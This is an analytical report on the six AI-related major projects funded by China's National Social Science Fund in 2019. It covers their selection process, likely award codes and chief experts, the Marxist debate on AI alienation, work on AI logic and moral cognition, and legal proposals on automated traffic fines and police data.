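# Artificial intelligence projects in the 2019 major-project round of China's National Social Science Fund

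## The fund, the 2019 call and the awards

The National Social Science Fund of China (the fund) is China's central state fund for research in philosophy and the social sciences. In Chinese administrative usage, that phrase also covers history, literature, linguistics, law and religious studies. In *12 PKU research projects obtain grants from the National Social Science Fund*, a Peking University news report, Liu (2019) describes the fund as the main source of money for such research. The National Office for Philosophy and Social Sciences (the Office), a bureau-level body under the Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party, runs the fund. The Office's predecessor dates from 1991. A Party committee, the National Leading Group for Philosophy and Social Sciences, gives final approval to the largest grants. The Central Committee decided to create this group in January 2018.

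The largest grants, called major projects, are team grants that institutions win by bidding on topics the Office publishes. In July 2019 the Office published 371 topics, six of which name artificial intelligence (AI) in their titles. The six come from Marxist philosophy, logic, policing law, journalism, moral psychology and education. The Office announced the awards in December 2019.

A major project usually receives 600,000 to 800,000 yuan, or roughly 85,000 to 115,000 US dollars at the exchange rate of the time. In the fund's 2019 annual competition for smaller grants, a "key" project received 350,000 yuan and an ordinary one 200,000, according to SHNU (2019), the news service of Shanghai Normal University, which put the number of ordinary grants at 3,185. A major project thus receives three to four times as much as an ordinary one, though this is still not much money for a team that has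 to work for about five years.

### From topic to award

A major project begins with a proposed title, but proposing one gives no claim to the grant. The Office requested titles for the 2019 round in its *关于征集2019年度国家社科基金重大项目选题的通知*, a notice to provincial planning offices, ministries and academies. Jilin University passed the request on to departments on 14 January in its *Notice on the topics of Major projects of the National Social Science* (2019), with forms due on 12 March.

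The Office allowed each key university directly under the Ministry of Education to submit eight to twelve topics, and each institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and each leading provincial research unit to submit three to five. Each institution's academic committee had to endorse its proposals, and every form needed about 3,000 characters on the scholarly basis of the topic, the state of research and the proposed line of inquiry. Specialists then judged the proposals anonymously and voted, and the Office chose topics for the call based on the votes. Anyone whose topic went into the call had to accept open competition for it.

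To be eligible, topics had to keep to the "correct political direction" and could not duplicate an existing major project or one funded by several other kinds of national grant. The Office also told institutions not to resubmit topics that were the same as or similar to ones they had offered before. A subject may therefore be missing from the 2019 list because an earlier round had already funded it, so its absence is only weak evidence that nobody was interested in it.

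The Office published the call, *2019年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2019), on 15 July 2019. It covered 26 disciplines and gave most weight to basic theory, but also included applied policy work and cross-disciplinary research. In principle, each topic would receive one award. Applicants proposing large databases or other long, expensive projects could submit their own budgets, and could receive further money after two years if reviewers found the work satisfactory.

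Only institutions could bid, including central ministries, universities, Party schools, social science academies and military colleges. Each team was led by one chief expert, the equivalent of a principal investigator elsewhere. Chief experts had to be full professors or hold an equivalent rank, or hold a leadership post at the level of a government department or bureau, and could bid for only one project. Scholars already leading a major project, or one of several comparable state grants, could not bid as chief experts. Most teams were limited to five sub-projects. The Office expected completion in about five years but set no uniform deadline.

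Bidders also had to choose a topic from the list, since the Office refused any they had devised themselves. This rule affects how the results should be interpreted, because a law professor who wanted a major grant in 2019 to study the regulation of algorithms would have had to fit the work under a published title.

Bids closed on 10 September. The Office checked eligibility and sent the eligible bids to specialists for review. Bidders could name up to two people they did not want as reviewers, but had no other say in who reviewed their bids. The specialists recommended winners, the leading group approved them, and the Office posted the names on its website for seven days. If nobody objected, it issued the award notices.

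Political criteria apply alongside academic ones throughout the procedure. Under the call, universities were to vet bids for political direction as well as scholarly quality, and the round's stated purpose was to serve the work of the Party and the state. The Office publishes the winners but not the reviewers' reasons, so the published results don't show how much the political criteria changed the outcome for any particular topic.

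### The six AI topics

The six topics in the table below come from the fund's published topic list. No award list or institutional record supports the entries marked "unconfirmed", and those marked "inferred" rest on the reasoning about award numbers further down.

| Topic | Title in English | Award number | Chief expert | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Marxist philosophical research on frontier questions of AI | 19ZDA018 (unconfirmed) | Sun Weiping (unconfirmed) | Shanghai University (unconfirmed) |
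| 44 | Philosophical reflection on AI and its logic against the background of big data | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 169 | Building the rule of law in policing against the background of big data and AI | 19ZDA165 (unconfirmed) | Yu Lingyun (unconfirmed) | Tsinghua University (unconfirmed) |
| 343 | Present use and future direction of AI in China's journalism and communication industry | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
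| 370 | Moral cognition and emotion among Chinese people: cross-disciplinary research in psychology, brain science and AI | 19ZDA363 (inferred) | Chao Liu (inferred) | Beijing Normal University (inferred) |
| 371 | AI to promote the future development of education | 19ZDA364 (inferred) | Gu Xiaoqing | East China Normal University (unconfirmed) |

The six AI topics make up 1.6% of the 371 on the list. If all six were awarded at the usual funding per project, the fund committed 3.6 to 4.8 million yuan to them, out of some 220 to 300 million for the whole list. For comparison, ten titles name big data, including two of the six AI topics, and eight name the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment and infrastructure.

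No title in the list contains the word "algorithm" or names AI ethics, AI risk or AI regulation. The closest is probably topic 169, a legal topic limited to how police powers should work when the police have big data and AI.

Risk was a popular subject, with fourteen titles containing the Chinese word for it (风险). Most of these are about finance, public debt, trade or supply. Topic 110 covers preventing major risks from frontier biotechnology, and topic 114 covers governing major risks from contemporary science and technology in general. The Office was therefore willing to link a particular new technology to serious danger in a title, as it did for biotechnology. A team could have studied AI under topic 114, although nothing in its wording suggests AI in particular.

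A search by title can also miss AI research. Topic 157 is about police investigation with big data and the protection of human rights, topic 164 is about legal safeguards for the digital economy, and topic 96 is about the social responsibility of platform companies. Research on any of these could become research on algorithms. Topic 327, on recognizing ancient bronze inscriptions by computer, and topic 345, on controlling the security of online information with methods from machine game-playing, call for AI techniques without using the name. The count of six includes only topics that the Office gave titles naming AI, so the round may well have funded more AI research than that.

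Two other lists from the same year are easy to confuse with this one. The fund ran a separate competition for major projects in the arts, and none of the 30 topics listed for it names AI. The 2019 guide of the National Education Sciences Planning programme includes the topic "research on AI and the development of future education", which in Chinese differs from topic 371 by only a few characters. The guide classes it as a key topic, and an article funded under it is not output of the major project.

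### The awards

According to BNUBS (2020), the business school of Beijing Normal University, the Office posted a proposed list of 364 projects on 22 November 2019. *The List Of Major Projects Of The National Social Science Fund* (2019), a notice of 26 November from a research centre at Nankai University, reports that two of the centre's professors had reached this stage. The approved list followed on 4 December, as Liu reported. Peking University had the most projects in the country, with twelve. None of the twelve mentions AI, and their subjects range from tax reduction to oracle bones.

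The proposed list is seven projects shorter than the list of topics. Some topics probably attracted no bid good enough to win, and the award codes lend this some support. Every award in the round has a code that begins with 19ZDA and ends in three digits. Jilin University gives the codes of two of its awards, and in both the last three digits are nine lower than the topic number. Topic 264, on rhyme dictionaries of the Song dynasty, became 19ZDA255, and topic 276, on the writer Lu Xun, became 19ZDA267.

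If the Office numbered the awards in topic order and made no more than one award per topic, the code of topic *t* would be *t* minus the number of earlier topics without an award. Jilin's two codes would then mean that nine topics before number 264 received no award and that every topic from 264 to 275 received one. Peking University's list fits the first assumption, since its twelve projects appear in order of topic number, from topic 1 to topic 326.

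The second assumption cannot be quite right, however, because nine unfunded topics would leave at most 362 awards, and the proposed list had 364. The numbering must have regained at least two places, perhaps because two teams won the same topic (the call allowed only one award per topic "in principle") or because the Office added or moved a project. It seems safe to infer that some topics had no winner, but the codes do not show how many or which ones, so one of the AI topics without a confirmed winner could be among them.

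The last two rows of the table depend on the same reasoning. Topic 371, the last in the call, certainly received an award. *Research on Artificial Intelligence to Promote the Development of Future Education*, a project record at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, lists Gu Xiaoqing as the project's leader and the amount as 800,000 yuan, the top of the usual range. If the codes run in topic order to 364, this topic should have the last code, 19ZDA364. The record dates the project from September 2019 to September 2024, but the starting date must be nominal because bidding was still open on 1 September.

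Counting back by one gives 19ZDA363 for topic 370. *When advisors do not know what is best for advisees*, a psychology paper on how uncertainty discourages people from giving advice, lists Chao Liu as the recipient of that award in its funding statement. An ethics committee at Beijing Normal University approved the experiments. The paper's subject fits topic 370, on moral cognition and emotion, but it would also fit topic 369, on trust and cooperation among the Chinese public, so the match is only likely.

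### The policy setting

The call came two years after the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic growth, and set a target of 2025 for a first body of AI laws, ethical norms and policies. *数据安全视域下的人工智能风险应对研究* (Wu and Shi, 2019), a law article on data security and AI risk, credits the plan with making AI a matter of national strategy. Wuhan University Library's *人文社科领域人工智能研究论文及基金项目分析* (2021), a survey of AI research in the humanities and social sciences, found rapid growth in Chinese papers on the subject after the plan appeared. On 17 June 2019, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight national principles for the governance of AI, including fairness, respect for privacy, safety and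 controllability, and shared responsibility. Universities had submitted their topics for the 2019 round long before then, and the round opened to bidders four weeks later, so the principles could at most have affected the Office's final choice among the proposals. The 2017 plan is the likelier background to the six titles, because it came early enough to influence the proposals themselves.

AI was already a common subject in the fund's other grants. Wuhan University Library counted 232 AI-related projects across the fund from 2017 to 2021, of which only sixteen were major projects (the count stops before the major awards of 2021). Law was among the leading disciplines. The 2019 call covered only one year's large grants, so the absence of AI regulation from its titles is weak evidence about whether Chinese legal scholars could get state money for the subject.

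### What counts as a project's output

An award of this kind can lead to dozens of articles, and a chief expert may also publish on the same subject before the award or with other money. This report therefore counts only acknowledged publications as a project's output, meaning papers or books that name the award as their funding. Chinese journals normally print a funding line with the grant's title and code, and the code is the part to rely on. English versions of the fund's name vary. The paper on advice uses "National Social Science Foundation", which readers could easily confuse with the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a separate agency listed in the same funding statement.

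The rule leaves out work that grew from a project but doesn't acknowledge it, and includes work only thinly connected to the project's title. *Comparisons make faces more attractive*, a study that used recordings of electrical activity in the brain, lists 19ZDA363 as one of twelve grants, together with a second major project from the following year. The acknowledgment doesn't show what share of the work the award paid for, or whether the experiment was part of the original bid. Facial attractiveness is some distance from moral cognition, and further still from AI. An acknowledgment links a publication to an award, but only the publication's content can show how far it answers the question in the project's title.

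## Philosophical projects on alienation, machine reasoning and moral cognition

Topics 18, 44 and 370 belong to Marxist philosophy, logic and moral psychology. The main argument connected with them is about alienation and comes from Sun Weiping, the Shanghai University philosopher who probably leads the project on topic 18. Sun published it in Chinese in issue 12 of 中国社会科学 (Social Sciences in China) in 2020, a year after the awards, and in English in 2022. The English abstract lists no funding, so it is uncertain whether the article is a product of the award.

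### Sun Weiping on the new alienation

In his *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, Karl Marx described alienation as a social condition in which people's own activity, and the things they make, become a power over them that they don't control. This differs from the everyday sense of alienation as a feeling of estrangement, because a worker can be alienated in Marx's sense and still feel content. Marx described four sides of this condition among wage workers. They don't own what they produce, and their work adds to their employers' wealth. They don't direct the work itself, and do it only because they have to earn a living. They lose the chance to exercise their species-being, Marx's term for the human capacity for free and conscious productive activity. Finally, they become estranged from other people.

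Sun (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings*, extends the idea of alienation to AI. Sun argues that people make AI, but as it reshapes society it becomes a "new external alien force" opposed to them. This follows Marx's account of a product that escapes its makers' control, but here the makers are people in general, not only factory workers.

Sun also argues that the whole society now depends on intelligent technology as its basic technical support, and that the technology therefore dominates people, sometimes openly and sometimes covertly. In Sun's view, people are becoming "vassals" and "slaves" of a fast-moving intelligent social system.

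Sun argues that as intelligent systems keep replacing human labour, the people Sun calls the "digital poor" gradually lose both the opportunity to work and the value they found in it. On this account, the global economic and social system then has no place for them, and their lives become empty and absurd. Sun adds that intelligent robots blur the line between humans and machines, which raises doubts about what a human being is and whether people keep their special position as conscious agents.

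As a remedy, Sun wants philosophers to develop a new theory of alienation for the age of intelligent machines. Sun also wants people to build an ideal society and further human evolution. People and intelligent machines should evolve and grow together in a shared "ecological system". The goal, taken from Marx, is the free and all-round development of human beings.

The step from dependence to domination is the weakest part of the argument. People depend on clean water and electricity without being slaves to either. Dependence becomes domination when someone or something can use it to direct people's lives and they can neither refuse nor object. This can happen with AI, for example when software sets a driver's routes and pay and no human manager will hear a complaint. But then it matters a great deal who owns the software and who wrote its rules, and calling the technology itself the alien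 force leaves those people out.

The claim about work has a different problem, because whether losing work leads to exclusion depends on how a society distributes income and respect. Sun's digital poor suffer from having no work at all, rather than from the conditions of their work, as Marx's alienated workers do. This is a real harm, and Sun has reason to call it new. But if people could live well without wages, losing a job to a machine would not shut them out of the economy, although some might still miss the work. Sun's call for an ideal society suggests that social arrangements matter as much as the technology, which is close to the position of Sun's main critic.

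### Wang Shuixing's reply

Wang Shuixing (2022) takes the opposite view in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"* (AI and the "new confirmation" of Marx's human essence). Wang teaches at Jiangxi Normal University and wrote the reply with a smaller 2019 grant from the same fund, so the fund was supporting both sides of the dispute if Sun does lead the project on topic 18. Wang cites Sun's 2020 article and regards the idea of a new alienation as doomsday talk, along with predictions of mass unemployment, a "useless class" and the end of humanity. He accepts, though, that warnings about alienation help people stay level-headed about technology. He also complains that Chinese scholars who blindly follow Western academic discourse lack confidence and originality.

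Wang's argument is based on Marx's view that human beings realize themselves through labour and that their essence lies in their social relations, not in a fixed quality inside each individual. Wang argues that AI enriches human nature in both respects. It takes over dull and exhausting work, leaving people with work that needs intuition, feeling and imagination. It also widens their relationships, as a smartphone does when it connects its owner to people and events around the world. On this view, AI is evidence of human creative power, much as earlier machines were, and human capacities have no final limit because technology keeps extending them. Wang includes gene editing and implanted chips among the possible extensions.

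Wang acknowledges that AI causes harm, but says the social system in which it is used determines whether it affirms or negates human nature. Under capitalism, companies use AI to exploit workers in less visible ways and to make some of them superfluous. If society controlled the same machines in common, people would gain free time for science, art and education. Wang therefore expects AI to end wage labour and the capitalist class, not humanity. Marx wrote that the hand-mill gave rise to feudal society and the steam-mill to industrial capitalism, and Wang adds that a "smart mill" will produce socialism and communism.

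But AI won't do this by itself. Wang says society has to change the system in which it uses AI and govern the technology in a socialist direction. He also calls for changes to law, ethics and the organization of labour, and for education that prepares people for creative work.

Wang says that human nature develops in whatever way technology develops. If that were true by definition, no effect of AI could count against his thesis, because any change in people would be a development of their nature. Elsewhere he accepts that technology can weaken people, so he needs an independent standard for telling development from damage, and he doesn't give one. He also reasons that because humans can create AI, they can surely create institutions to govern it, but being able to invent something doesn't guarantee being able to control it.

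The claim about capitalism may be right, but it is difficult to test. Wang does not compare similar AI systems in capitalist and socialist workplaces. He also expects alienation to last throughout the long transition to communism, so he could attribute any alienation in present-day China to the incomplete transition.

Another weak point is the limit Wang sets on what machines can do. He quotes Liu Wei's claim, in a 2021 book, that AI creates nothing new and only carries out what people already know how to do. This is no longer true, since AI systems now produce original results, and Wang's confidence that humans will keep doing the creative work loses much of its support. His earlier paper, *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* (a reflection on AI through Marx's labour theory of value), shows why he might want such a limit. The theory holds that human labour is the only source of economic value, and Wang writes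 that accepting that AI can fully replace human labour means rejecting the theory, and with it the foundations of classical Marxism. This explains why the question matters to Marxists, but it isn't evidence about what machines will be able to do.

### Cause and remedy

The two philosophers agree on the goal and on much of the damage, but disagree about what causes the damage. Sun attributes it to the technology's position in society, so the remedy has to include a new relationship between people and machines. Wang blames capital and would change who controls the machines and for what purpose.

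Suppose that software assigns every task in a warehouse, and that the workers then take over the company. They now share the profits, and nobody loses an income when the software takes over a job. Wang's account explains this improvement well, and Sun's account of the digital poor adds little to it. But the software might still decide who does what, and how fast, by methods that none of the new owners understand, so they would be obeying a system that they legally control. Sun's worry about domination therefore still applies, and Wang's remedy doesn't deal with it unless common control includes the ability to understand and overrule the system. Sun's remedy of "joint evolution" doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't specify which decisions people should keep for themselves.

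A later Marxist paper by Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025), *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度*, on how far AI can emancipate labour, combines the two positions. They agree with Wang that AI provides technical conditions for emancipation and that capital's control of the technology obstructs it. They also agree with Sun that AI creates new forms of alienated labour, including hidden work that produces no physical goods. They see open-source communities as a form of resistance, but one too weak to break capital's control, and look to Chinese socialism for the solution. The paper has no known connection to the 2019 awards.

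One publication, a Chinese article from 2024, acknowledges the award. Its funding line gives the code 19ZDA018, and both the code and the subject fit topic 18. The article is about a "research singularity", a point at which intelligent systems would surpass people in humanities research. It treats this as possible and discusses how anyone would recognize it, whether an intelligent system could count as a researcher, who would own the rights to its findings, and who would still be a "qualified researcher". These questions are narrower than Sun's and easier to act on, because universities and journals already have to decide whom to credit for work done with AI.

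### The logic behind AI

Topic 44 in the Office's call, on AI and its logic, has no confirmed winner or award number, so no paper can yet count as the project's output. Two papers by other Chinese philosophers show what the subject involves.

Long Xiao and Ren Xiaoming (2023), in *东方逻辑发展对推进人工智能逻辑发展的启示*, compare the logic of AI with the logical traditions of India and China. The fund supported their work through a separate grant from 2022. They begin with the early decades of AI, when researchers treated reasoning as deduction, with programs applying fixed rules to given statements to derive others. By the 1970s it was clear that this approach would not deliver what its supporters had promised, including a program that could beat the world chess champion within ten years. Some researchers turned to non-monotonic logic, in which, unlike in classical logic, new information can overturn an earlier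 conclusion. A program might conclude that a shop is open because it is Tuesday, then withdraw that conclusion when told that it is a public holiday. Neural networks moved further from deduction by learning patterns from data.

To show where classical logic fails, Long and Ren use an ancient Greek puzzle. Electra knows that Orestes is her brother. A man is standing in front of her, and she doesn't know that he is her brother. The man is Orestes. Write *K* for "Electra knows that", *B(x)* for "*x* is her brother", *o* for Orestes and *m* for the man. The premises are then:

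*K B(o)*, not *K B(m)*, and *m = o*.

Classical logic allows replacing a name with another name for the same thing. Replacing *o* with *m* in the first statement gives *K B(m)*, which contradicts the second. The rule fails here because what Electra knows depends on how she thinks of the man as well as on who he is. Long and Ren conclude that a logic for AI must deal with what statements mean as well as whether they are true. They add that validity, the guarantee that true premises lead to a true conclusion, is not enough for AI, because an inference also has to be feasible and economical to carry out.

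Long and Ren find similar concerns in the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which used five-part arguments such as this one: sound is impermanent; it is produced; whatever is produced is impermanent, as a pot is; sound is produced in this way; therefore sound is impermanent. Buddhist critics thought some of the parts were redundant, as they would be in a purely deductive proof. Nyāya philosophers kept all five, especially the example of the pot, because they held that people can reason only about what they can experience. Long and Ren see a resemblance to modern AI, which also relies on experience and mixes deduction with other kinds of inference. They recommend studying AI's reasoning on its own terms rather than as an application of Western deductive logic.

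Long and Ren's history supports the modest claim that deduction doesn't describe everything AI systems do. Their comparison with India is less convincing, because a pot in a debate is a single familiar example meant to persuade an opponent, while a neural network is trained to fit very large numbers of examples. They also don't name any technique from the Indian tradition that AI researchers could use. The puzzle about Electra proves less than they suggest, since logicians have formal systems for reasoning about knowledge that restrict the faulty substitution.

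Huang Shanshan (2021), in *因果推理研究的认知进路*, takes up a more specific problem, that of how a machine could learn causes from data. Huang discusses causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. They rely on the causal Markov condition: once the direct causes of a variable are known, other variables that it does not itself affect provide no further information about it. For variables *x₁* to *xₙ*, this makes it possible to break the overall probability into small parts:

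*P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)*

Falling air pressure, for example, moves a barometer and also brings a storm. The barometer predicts the storm, but someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more from it. If the pressure is missing from the data, the barometer and the storm will still be correlated, and a program that assumes the condition will wrongly connect them with an arrow.

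Huang argues that the condition is difficult to justify as an objective fact about the world. She examines an alternative that treats causal relations as part of how reasoners organize what they know, which brings the machine's model closer to causation as people understand it. But a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what will happen to the patient, and a model that only matches how people think about causes could repeat their mistakes.

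### Moral cognition and AI

Liu Chao of Beijing Normal University was chief expert of the project on topic 370, under award 19ZDA363, according to his research group's website, Liu Chao Lab. The project ran from 2020 to 2023 and finished with a rating of "excellent". Liu studies how emotions such as guilt, shame and gratitude affect moral behaviour, often by measuring brain activity. He had previously led a major project on how Chinese people think about one another, from 2013 to 2017.

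Two papers are known to acknowledge the award: *When advisors do not know what is best for advisees* and the study of attractive faces. Neither is an experiment on moral judgment or about AI. Other papers by the group fit the project's title better. A publication list from Beijing Normal University's IDG/McGovern Institute for Brain Research contains nine of Liu's papers from 2020 to 2022. One reports that gratitude can lead people to break moral rules, and another examines how the brain produces this effect. A third reports that people under acute stress became more likely to help a stranger but no more likely to punish a wrongdoer. The list doesn't include funding sources, so these papers can't be credited to the award. None of the nine titles mentions AI, although the Office's title for the project gave it the same prominence as psychology and brain science.

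AI became prominent in Liu's published work after the project ended. Guo, Su and colleagues (2025), including Liu, review how AI affects human morality. They distinguish four situations, in which AI acts on a person's behalf, gives advice, works alongside people or serves as a moral example. In each, they find both good and bad effects on how people behave, which they trace to changes in moral thinking, moral emotion and how people expect others to judge them. They also call for research on long-term effects.

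Jin Shaoxiong and Liu Chao (2025), in *由"心"及"智"*, conversely ask what human psychology can contribute to AI. They focus on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. After reviewing current methods and how they fail, they propose building psychological mechanisms into AI design. They discuss this at four levels: the goals of alignment, the system's motivation, its cognitive abilities and the evolution of its social behaviour. They expect this approach to make AI more trustworthy and bring it closer to human values.

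Liu's own research suggests a difficulty with this proposal. If gratitude can lead people to treat others unjustly, an AI system that copied the human mechanism might copy the injustice as well. Designers would have to choose which parts of human moral psychology to reproduce, and they couldn't make that choice from behavioral experiments alone, because it depends on how people ought to behave.

Neither 2025 paper acknowledges 19ZDA363. Their funding came mainly from the National Natural Science Foundation and other science programmes. Jin and Liu also acknowledge a Beijing city grant for "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems more capable than humans. Liu Chao Lab puts his share of that grant at 2 million yuan, two and a half times his entire major award. Liu became deputy director of the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment in 2025, and in 2026 took a research post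 at an institute for AI safety and governance. Liu Chao Lab's *Featured Research* now lists applying findings on moral cognition and emotion to AI safety among the group's main interests. The major award may have helped prepare this work, since it paid for research on closely related questions.

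## Projects on policing, journalism and education

The policing project, topic 169, has produced detailed proposals for new legal rules. Two articles by Yu Lingyun, a law professor at Tsinghua University, acknowledge the award and print its code, 19ZDA165, beside the topic's title. This confirms the code and makes it very likely that Yu led the project.

### Automated traffic fines

Yu Lingyun's *交警非现场执法的规范构建* (2021) examines the rules for "off-site enforcement", in which cameras and sensors record an offence and no officer meets the driver. Chinese traffic police use it against speeding, running red lights, illegal parking, unfastened seat belts, phone use at the wheel and driving a car on days when the city restricts its use.

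How much of the process is automated depends on the penalty. For a warning or a fine of up to 200 yuan (about 30 US dollars), the vehicle's owner can use an app or a self-service website to view the recorded offence, accept it and pay. The system then issues the penalty decision. Anyone who objects can stop partway, and the case goes back to an officer. Larger fines and the loss of a licence always go through the ordinary procedure. Yu describes the software as a rule-based system that matches offences to preset penalties. It cannot reduce a fine or excuse a driver, so Yu would limit it to minor cases.

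The legal basis for the practice is Article 114 of the Road Traffic Safety Law of 2003. Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, as revised in 2021, extended the core of the traffic rules to other government agencies. Agencies must use equipment that meets the standards, put it in reasonable and clearly marked places, and publish the locations. They must also tell people promptly what they are accused of and give them an easy electronic way to respond.

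Yu compares these rules with court judgments and finds that judges have mostly upheld automated fines, leaving drivers with weaker protection than they had when an officer stopped them.

### A parking fine from camera to court

Under Article 93 of the traffic law, an officer who finds a driver waiting in an illegally parked car must tell the driver to move, and can impose a fine only if the driver refuses. A camera can't give that warning, but Shanghai courts have accepted a roadside sign as a substitute and treated a stop of more than three minutes as an offence. A driver who waits for ten minutes in front of a camera therefore gets a fine where an officer would have given a warning.

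The camera stores its pictures, and staff check them against technical standards before entering the offence in the police system. Under rules from 2020, the police must make the record available for lookup on the same day and notify the driver or owner within five days by app, text message or post.

If the owner accepts the record in the app, the system produces a decision with an electronic seal and a serial number. Some owners pay only to pass a vehicle inspection, or because they think they can't get the decision document otherwise. Yu argues that paying doesn't mean agreeing, and at least one appeal court has ruled the same way. The owner can still ask for administrative reconsideration (a review within the government) or sue, within the time limit.

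A lawsuit over the record usually fails if the owner sues before accepting a penalty, because courts regard the record as a preparatory step that has not yet affected anyone's rights. The owner has to file an objection with the police first, through their website, app or service counter, and the police where the offence took place must check the record and reply.

If the case reaches a judge, the police normally show that the camera's certificate was valid and that there were warning signs. Courts have not required maintenance records. Yu thinks the police should have to produce them, especially the most recent one, when a driver questions the equipment. Judges have also accepted photographs that fall short of the technical standards, if the evidence as a whole proves the offence. Drivers can plead an emergency or an obstacle in the road, but Yu found these defences rarely succeed.

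In a case against the traffic police of Shanghai's Huangpu district, the two sides disagreed about how the technology worked. The court considered whether the police had tested the system properly before using it, whether it had an obvious scientific flaw that they couldn't explain, and whether it had led to many objections. It didn't try to settle the technical dispute or call an expert. This is a sensible way to judge a system in general, but it is less useful to a driver who complains that a normally reliable camera made a mistake once and who can't easily learn how many other people have objected.

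### The proposed duties

Yu mainly proposes that the police send two notices. The system would text the owner a warning as soon as the camera recorded an offence, before anyone had checked the pictures. If the car left within a reasonable time, the system would drop the record. Otherwise, staff would check it, and the police would send a formal notice with instructions for viewing the evidence. In the parking example, the driver would again have the chance to leave without a fine.

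The proposal would also help drivers who don't realize that they are breaking a rule. In a case from Hainan, two people had been caught speeding repeatedly, and the court accepted that the lack of prompt notice had misled them to some extent. The police would lose some fines, but they would stop more offences in progress.

Yu would also require the police to give priority to places with many accidents, traffic jams or serious offences, space cameras reasonably, and keep nearby signs and road markings clear. Each electronic decision would need an official seal and a serial number, but no officer's signature. Courts and review bodies have disagreed on whether a signature is necessary. The right to challenge a fine after paying it would become part of the traffic law.

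Other proposals give the police more power. Different offices of the Ministry of Public Security have issued conflicting guidance on whether several recordings of an offence in progress count as one offence or several. Yu favours counting several, with a fixed interval between them. The interval for driving on a restricted day would be three hours, as in existing local practice. Recordings at 8:00, 9:30 and 11:30 would then count as two offences. Yu argues that the police know about an offence as soon as a camera detects it, and that this knowledge legally ends the offence, so any later driving is a new one. This is hard to accept when the driver does not know about the recording, so Yu also wants clear signs and instant texts.

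Yu also wants to stop the trade in penalty points. Drivers who collect twelve points must take a course and an examination, so some pay other licence holders to take the blame for their offences. Under Yu's proposal, the actual driver would receive the fine and the points, and the owner a public reprimand for failing to supervise the car. After three reprimands in a year, the police could suspend the car's plates for three months. Yu acknowledges that the rules on repeated offences and on owners take away rights or add duties.

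The legal scholar Ma Yanxin has argued that automation makes existing fines too harsh. Ma's reasoning uses a simple formula:

*expected cost of an offence = probability of a penalty × size of the penalty*

If officers catch one offence in twenty and the fine is 200 yuan, each offence costs a driver 10 yuan on average. If cameras catch nine in ten, the average cost rises to 180 yuan, even though the legislature has not changed the fine. Ma would lower the fines or issue automated penalties less often. Yu replies that the punishment should match the harm, and that a red-light offence is equally harmful whether an officer or a camera sees it. But Yu also suggests exempting harmless offences from automated enforcement, or excusing first offences if better software allows it. This would also reduce the number of fines, so the two positions differ less in practice than they appear to.

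### Police data beyond traffic

*数字政府的法治建构* (Yu, 2022), which Yu lists among the main results of the award, extends the argument to digital government in general. Yu distinguishes internal administration, in which agencies instruct their own staff and lower offices, from external administration, which affects the rights of citizens and companies. An official document is usually enough for internal matters, but in external ones agencies need a basis in law before they take away a right or impose a duty.

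A city can order its own departments to connect publicly funded surveillance cameras to a shared police platform, but it needs a law or regulation to make a private company connect its cameras or install them to a required technical standard. This matters in practice because Beijing and the city of Quzhou have both worked to link their video systems.

The software can also restrict the police. Traffic officers use handheld devices in which every known offence has a number and a preset penalty. If an offence isn't on the list, the officer can't add it and has to choose the nearest match. Ministries and provincial governments usually design such systems, and local officers can't change them. Yu wants the designers to leave room for additions and corrections, so that software doesn't replace an officer's judgment.

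Yu argues that predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crime, poses a privacy risk that legal checks at the point of collection may miss. Many of the items collected look harmless individually, and by the time a forecast identifies a possible harm to someone, the police have already collected and shared the data. Yu would address such problems with technology where possible, for instance by restricting who can log in to a database of faces and recording every search, and would change the law where technology can't solve them.

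Yu is confident that agencies will use AI cautiously because they remain responsible for the results, and dismisses some research on fully automated discretion as "legal fairy tales". But in the same article, Yu cites Wang Zhengxin's finding that officers who use automated penalty systems tend to let the machine decide in practice. This is evidence against Yu's view, because an agency can keep formal responsibility while its staff approve whatever the software suggests. The technical limits on machine judgment that Yu relied on in 2022 are also weaker now.

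Yu also argues that the Chinese public worries about face recognition and video surveillance but still welcomes them as protection against crime, citing a technology website rather than a survey. The government has since tightened the rules. *人脸识别技术应用安全管理办法* (Cyberspace Administration of China and Ministry of Public Security, 2025), which took effect on 1 June 2025, requires anyone who uses face recognition to have a specific purpose and sufficient need, and to choose the method that affects people least. These requirements are directly relevant to Yu's earlier suggestion that traffic cameras could one day recognize drivers' faces to assign penalty points.

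The project has no established link to these rules or to any other law or official advice. Yu's 2021 article discusses Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law as already adopted, so the provision can't be counted as a result of the article. But Yu mentions taking part in expert discussions and in developing rules, so ideas from the research could have reached officials without a citation.

### Stronger limits on the police

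Topic 157, on big-data criminal investigation and the protection of human rights, has no confirmed winner, and no publication can yet be attributed to it. Its official title emphasizes rights more than topic 169's does, but the title is weak evidence of how far the research would limit the state. Work by other legal scholars shows that such limits could go further than Yu's.

Jiang Yong (2024) argues in *算法时代警察权的隐性扩张及其应对* that algorithms have expanded police power in ways that have gone unnoticed in the legal system. Police used to act to prevent a danger, but now they act earlier, on a predicted risk. They can also analyse data separately from any power to collect it. Jiang wants official lists of police algorithms, a dedicated body to supervise them and preventive lawsuits, which people could bring before a decision harms them. Courts in Yu's traffic cases usually turn away drivers who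 sue before they are penalised, so the lawsuits Jiang proposes would give citizens a remedy sooner.

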